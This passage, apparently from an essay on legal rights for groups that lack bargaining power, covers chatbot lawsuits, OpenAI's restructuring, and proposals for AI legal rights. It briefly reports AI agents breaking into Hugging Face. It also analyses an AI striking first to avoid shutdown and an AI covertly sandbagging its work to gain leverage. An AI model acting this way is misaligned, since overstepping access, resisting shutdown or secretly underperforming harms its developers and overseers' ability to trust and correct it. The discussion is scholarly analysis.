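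Three months later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him many times to seek help.

OpenAI added parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Character.AI went further and in November 2025 stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. That is better evidence of a constraint than parental controls are, because the company gave up the activity that had attracted those users. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of several other families, so no jury decided whether a developer is responsible for what its chatbot tells a child.

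In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable for knowingly harming children. Kentucky sued Character Technologies under its consumer protection law in January 2026, and other states have since sued chatbot makers.

California's legislature passed two bills in response to such cases, and in October 2025 Governor Newsom signed the milder one. Senate Bill 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. This right to sue is narrower than the one under BIPA, which doesn't require proof of harm.

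The second bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it might lead to a total ban on such products for minors. He may have been right, since some teenagers find chatbots useful. But the result also resembles that of other AI laws, which kept procedures and disclosures but lost a broader duty to prevent harm.

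Children also received unusual treatment in the fight over preemption. When senators tried to save the federal moratorium on state AI laws in mid-2025, they offered to exempt child safety laws, but only those that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise, soon withdrew her support, and the moratorium collapsed.

In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump included another exemption, telling officials not to propose overriding state child-safety laws when they drafted a federal AI law. That instruction covers only the drafting of legislation, so it doesn't stop the Justice Department from challenging a state's child-safety law in court. The exemptions do show that politicians think openly attacking child protection would hurt them.

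### What a good proxy supplies

Children succeed partly because they have unusually good proxies. A proxy needs to know about a violation, have the legal power to act on it, and have a reason to continue when the case becomes expensive. Garcia and the Raines could read their sons' conversations, the law let them sue, and both families still cared about the outcome a year later.

Colorado's attorney general has the legal power to act for the accountant in Denver but may never learn that her letter is missing. The Kenyan moderators' lawyers know about the alleged violations and have persisted for years, but they can't stop parliament from changing the law.

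Public sympathy for harmed children gives elected officials a reason to act on their behalf. Many voters and legislators are parents who can imagine the same harm happening to their own child. They also rarely blame a child for using a product carelessly, though they might blame an adult.

Sympathy for children also has limits, as the EU's asylum database, Eurodac, shows. Since June 2026, authorities have had to record the fingerprints and facial images of children aged six and over, where the minimum age used to be 14. EU governments say this helps trace missing children and protect them from traffickers, and it may well do so. But parents in Paris or Berlin would probably not accept a similar rule for all six-year-olds. Migrant children have the same needs as other children, but many have no parent nearby, and few have one who can vote.

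### OpenAI's duty to the public

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A charity's directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, so this promise had more legal force than an ordinary company pledge. But when a charity exists for everybody, no ordinary member of the public can sue to enforce its purpose. That job belongs mainly to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. When Elon Musk sued over the company's change of direction, he relied on having donated to it.

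In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the two attorneys general. In October they agreed not to oppose a revised version, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Their main conditions were:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
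- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of major changes to how the company is run.

These conditions go further than the usual duties of a public benefit corporation. Most of them are rules about who decides, which some theorists expect to last longer than bans on particular conduct. However, the boards of the Foundation and the company had almost the same members at first, and a committee can hardly act as an independent check if the people who appoint it also run the business.

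The public also gave something up when OpenAI restructured. Under the old structure, investors' returns were capped, and everything above the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises enough. This leaves it better off unless the company becomes extraordinarily valuable, which is the case the caps were written for. Suppose, with invented figures, that the caps had entitled investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old structure and would have $260 billion now. If it were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4 trillion under the old structure and would have $1.3 trillion now, leaving aside the extra shares.

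The hardest test of the new conditions so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's agreement with Rob Bonta, who had negotiated California's conditions, didn't stop him from suing the company four months later. But neither of the laws cited on the first page of his complaint concerns charities. A claim that OpenAI's directors had misjudged what benefits humanity would be very hard to prove.

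The safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also tested the attorneys general's conditions by appealing to the company's safety committees. Neither the researchers nor the public can enforce those conditions. If a committee ignores such an appeal, only the attorneys general can respond, and they have other interests to consider. Bonta, for example, listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California among the agreement's benefits when he announced it in 2025.

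### AI systems

AI systems are the extreme case because the law treats them as property. A model can't own anything, make a binding contract or bring a lawsuit. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have also passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

Developers have made a few promises to benefit their models. In 2025, Anthropic pledged to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it had released publicly. No outsider can enforce this pledge, and because storage is cheap, it is weak evidence that the company would honour an expensive promise.

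Some scholars think humans should grant AI systems rights for humans' own safety. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider a future AI system that can plan and has different goals from ours. If people can switch it off or change its goals whenever they like, it has a reason to strike first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does.

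Suppose each side can leave the other alone or attack it. If both stay peaceful, each gets 3. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue over harms. If the resulting trade raises each side's payoff from peace from 3 to 7, a surprise attack worth 5 is no longer the better choice. Peace is then stable if each side trusts the other, but it isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects to be attacked still prefers to attack. Salib and Goldstein think a bare promise not to delete an AI system would do much less, because people would gain nothing from keeping the promise.

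Critics such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worry that rights would make it harder to shut down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law could accommodate both AI rights and shutdown. They distinguish switching a system off from destroying it. If someone pauses a system and saves its weights and state, it could later continue as before. That would restrict its liberty, which the law already allows for people in quarantine or awaiting trial, as long as the authorities follow a fair procedure. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

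Alexander and Simon don't propose rights for current systems. Their conditions for legal personhood could include a persistent identity, consciousness, and the ability to keep promises, and they suggest that a system nobody could align with human values probably wouldn't qualify. They go further than Salib and Goldstein on which rights a system would need. Corporate-style personhood would be enough for trade, but a state can dissolve a corporation at will, so they expect that a system worried about its survival would need the more secure rights of a natural person.

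Their argument addresses what courts could permit, but not the practical problem that a suspended system can't ask anyone to switch it back on. Unless regular reviews took place and someone represented the system at them, a pause could last forever and amount to deletion.

### Would a useful AI have bargaining power?

Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on each side continuing to need the other. A developer can retrain a model that refuses to work, or go back to an earlier version, whereas a studio can't replace a striking screenwriter with a copy of her who doesn't object. A model's refusal to do valuable work would therefore do the developer lasting harm only if the developer couldn't remove it cheaply or couldn't detect it. A system that secretly did poor work would have some power whatever its legal status, but using that power would also be a good reason not to trust it with rights.

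People's usefulness to the AI is equally uncertain. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because he frees her to spend more time on surgery. The argument works as long as the AI's time is scarce. If it could make another copy of itself for less than a person's wages, it would have little reason to hire the person. Trade would then give it almost no additional reason to keep the peace, so the proposal would protect people least when AI was most powerful.

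Users have already given one model some temporary protection. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users who had grown attached to it protested. The company restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it about six months later, in February 2026. Some users felt sympathy for the model, but the risk to OpenAI was losing their subscriptions.

### Three substitutes and how they fail

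Proxies, sympathy and private suits can each do some of the work of bargaining power, but they fail in different ways.

A proxy fails a rights-holder when their interests diverge. Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, European governments want control of their borders, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement of a law that only he could enforce. Even without being corrupt, each had something to gain from a compromise whose harm fell on someone else. Parents are more reliable because they share their child's loss, and nonprofits can be too if they have enough money to litigate for years.

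Sympathy doesn't lead to legal protection when people can't see the harm or don't identify with the victim. A grieving parent can testify before a legislature, but a rejected job applicant usually has no story to tell. Even strong sympathy tends to produce protection only against the harm that made the news, so a law on suicidal conversations does nothing for a child whom school software wrongly flags for cheating.

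Private suits are the closest substitute for bargaining because they don't depend on anyone's goodwill. But lawyers will take a case only if they expect to be paid. Suppose a case costs $50,000 to bring, each claimant could win $1,000, and the lawyer keeps a third. With an even chance of winning, the lawyer needs at least 300 claimants to break even. Statutes with fixed damages, like BIPA, make such cases possible, but contracts can block them by forcing each person into private arbitration.

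A suit also needs a court with power over the developer and claimants who are able to wait for a ruling. The Kenyan moderators found such a court, but their claims have still not been decided. One of them told allAfrica that they receive no mental health care and that most are getting worse.
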